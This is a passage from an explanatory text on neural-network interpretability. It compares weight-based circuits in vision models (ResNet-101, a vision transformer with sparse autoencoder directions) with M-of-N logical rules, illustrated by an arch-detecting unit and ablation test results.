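ResNet-101 has about 32,500 channels, counted at the output of each block, so a circuit with 34% of them has about 11,000, too many for anyone to read. The search narrows down where to look, but it doesn't describe any of the channels or explain why the weights between them have the values they do. The curve circuit is an explanation because someone worked out what each group of weights contributes.

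*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) makes circuits easier to read by searching over sparse autoencoder directions instead of units and keeping only a few directions per layer. In one example, the three strongest directions per layer plausibly explain how a transformer recognises a Granny Smith apple. Green comes first, then round shapes, then round fruit, and finally a direction for that kind of apple. In another, a direction for the upper half of a curve builds on simpler curves, which build on lines, which build on colour contrasts. InceptionV1, a very different kind of network, has much the same sequence, which is good evidence that networks tend to find similar circuits.

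The same work shows that a circuit's apparent quality depends heavily on the test. Averaged over a range of circuit sizes, a circuit on its own preserved 94% of a category's score when it was made of autoencoder directions and 61% when it was made of ordinary neurons in a standard transformer. Removing the circuit eliminated 99.6% of the score, but removing a random set of directions eliminated 78%. A further test silences a circuit's members in one layer and measures how much the activity of its members in later layers falls. The drop was 55%, against 36% for random sets. The difference is real but suggests that many of the traced connections are weak.

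This method also keeps the unwanted cues that the other two tend to remove. For freight cars, the circuit included a direction for graffiti. Silencing such directions for seven categories made the transformer better at telling images of the real objects from images with only the misleading cue. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where guessing would give 0.5. Overall accuracy barely changed.

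### A circuit and a rule for the same unit

The arch unit makes it possible to compare a circuit with a logical rule directly. Take nine conditions: the three matching line detectors are active and the other six are not, where "active" means above 0.5. If every detector gave exactly 0 or 1, the unit's output would be at least 2 exactly when eight or more of the nine conditions hold. As with the edge filter, an M-of-N rule would then be exact, but graded inputs break it:

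| Input | Unit's output | Conditions that hold | Rule predicts at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch at full contrast | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| The same arch, middle detector silenced | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Sharp corner with no level part | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Level line | 0 | 5 | No |
| Cross-hatching | 0 | 3 | No |
| Arch at 60% contrast | 1.8 | 9 | Yes |
| Arch at 40% contrast | 1.2 | 6 | No |
| Blank image | 0 | 6 | No |

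The rule is wrong for the arch at 60% contrast, and it gives the same output for an arch at 40% contrast as for a blank image. The next layer can distinguish these two because it receives 1.2 for the arch and 0 for the blank image. But the rule correctly predicts the effect of silencing the middle detector, which rules from a decision tree often would not.

It gets this right because it comes from the weights, where anyone can see which detectors are connected to the arch unit. A rule learned only from a table of activations could pick a line detector with no connection to that unit, much as a rule could pick filter A in the street classifier.

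The rule is still easier to check. Exceptions to a description such as "the unit adds up short pieces of curve along an arc" can't be counted until someone turns it into a working program, as the curve researchers did. Rules can also explain the network's decisions. ERIC's 25 rules for road scenes lead to a label, whereas the curve circuit explains only how the network detects a curve, and many layers of partly understood units lie between that and any category.
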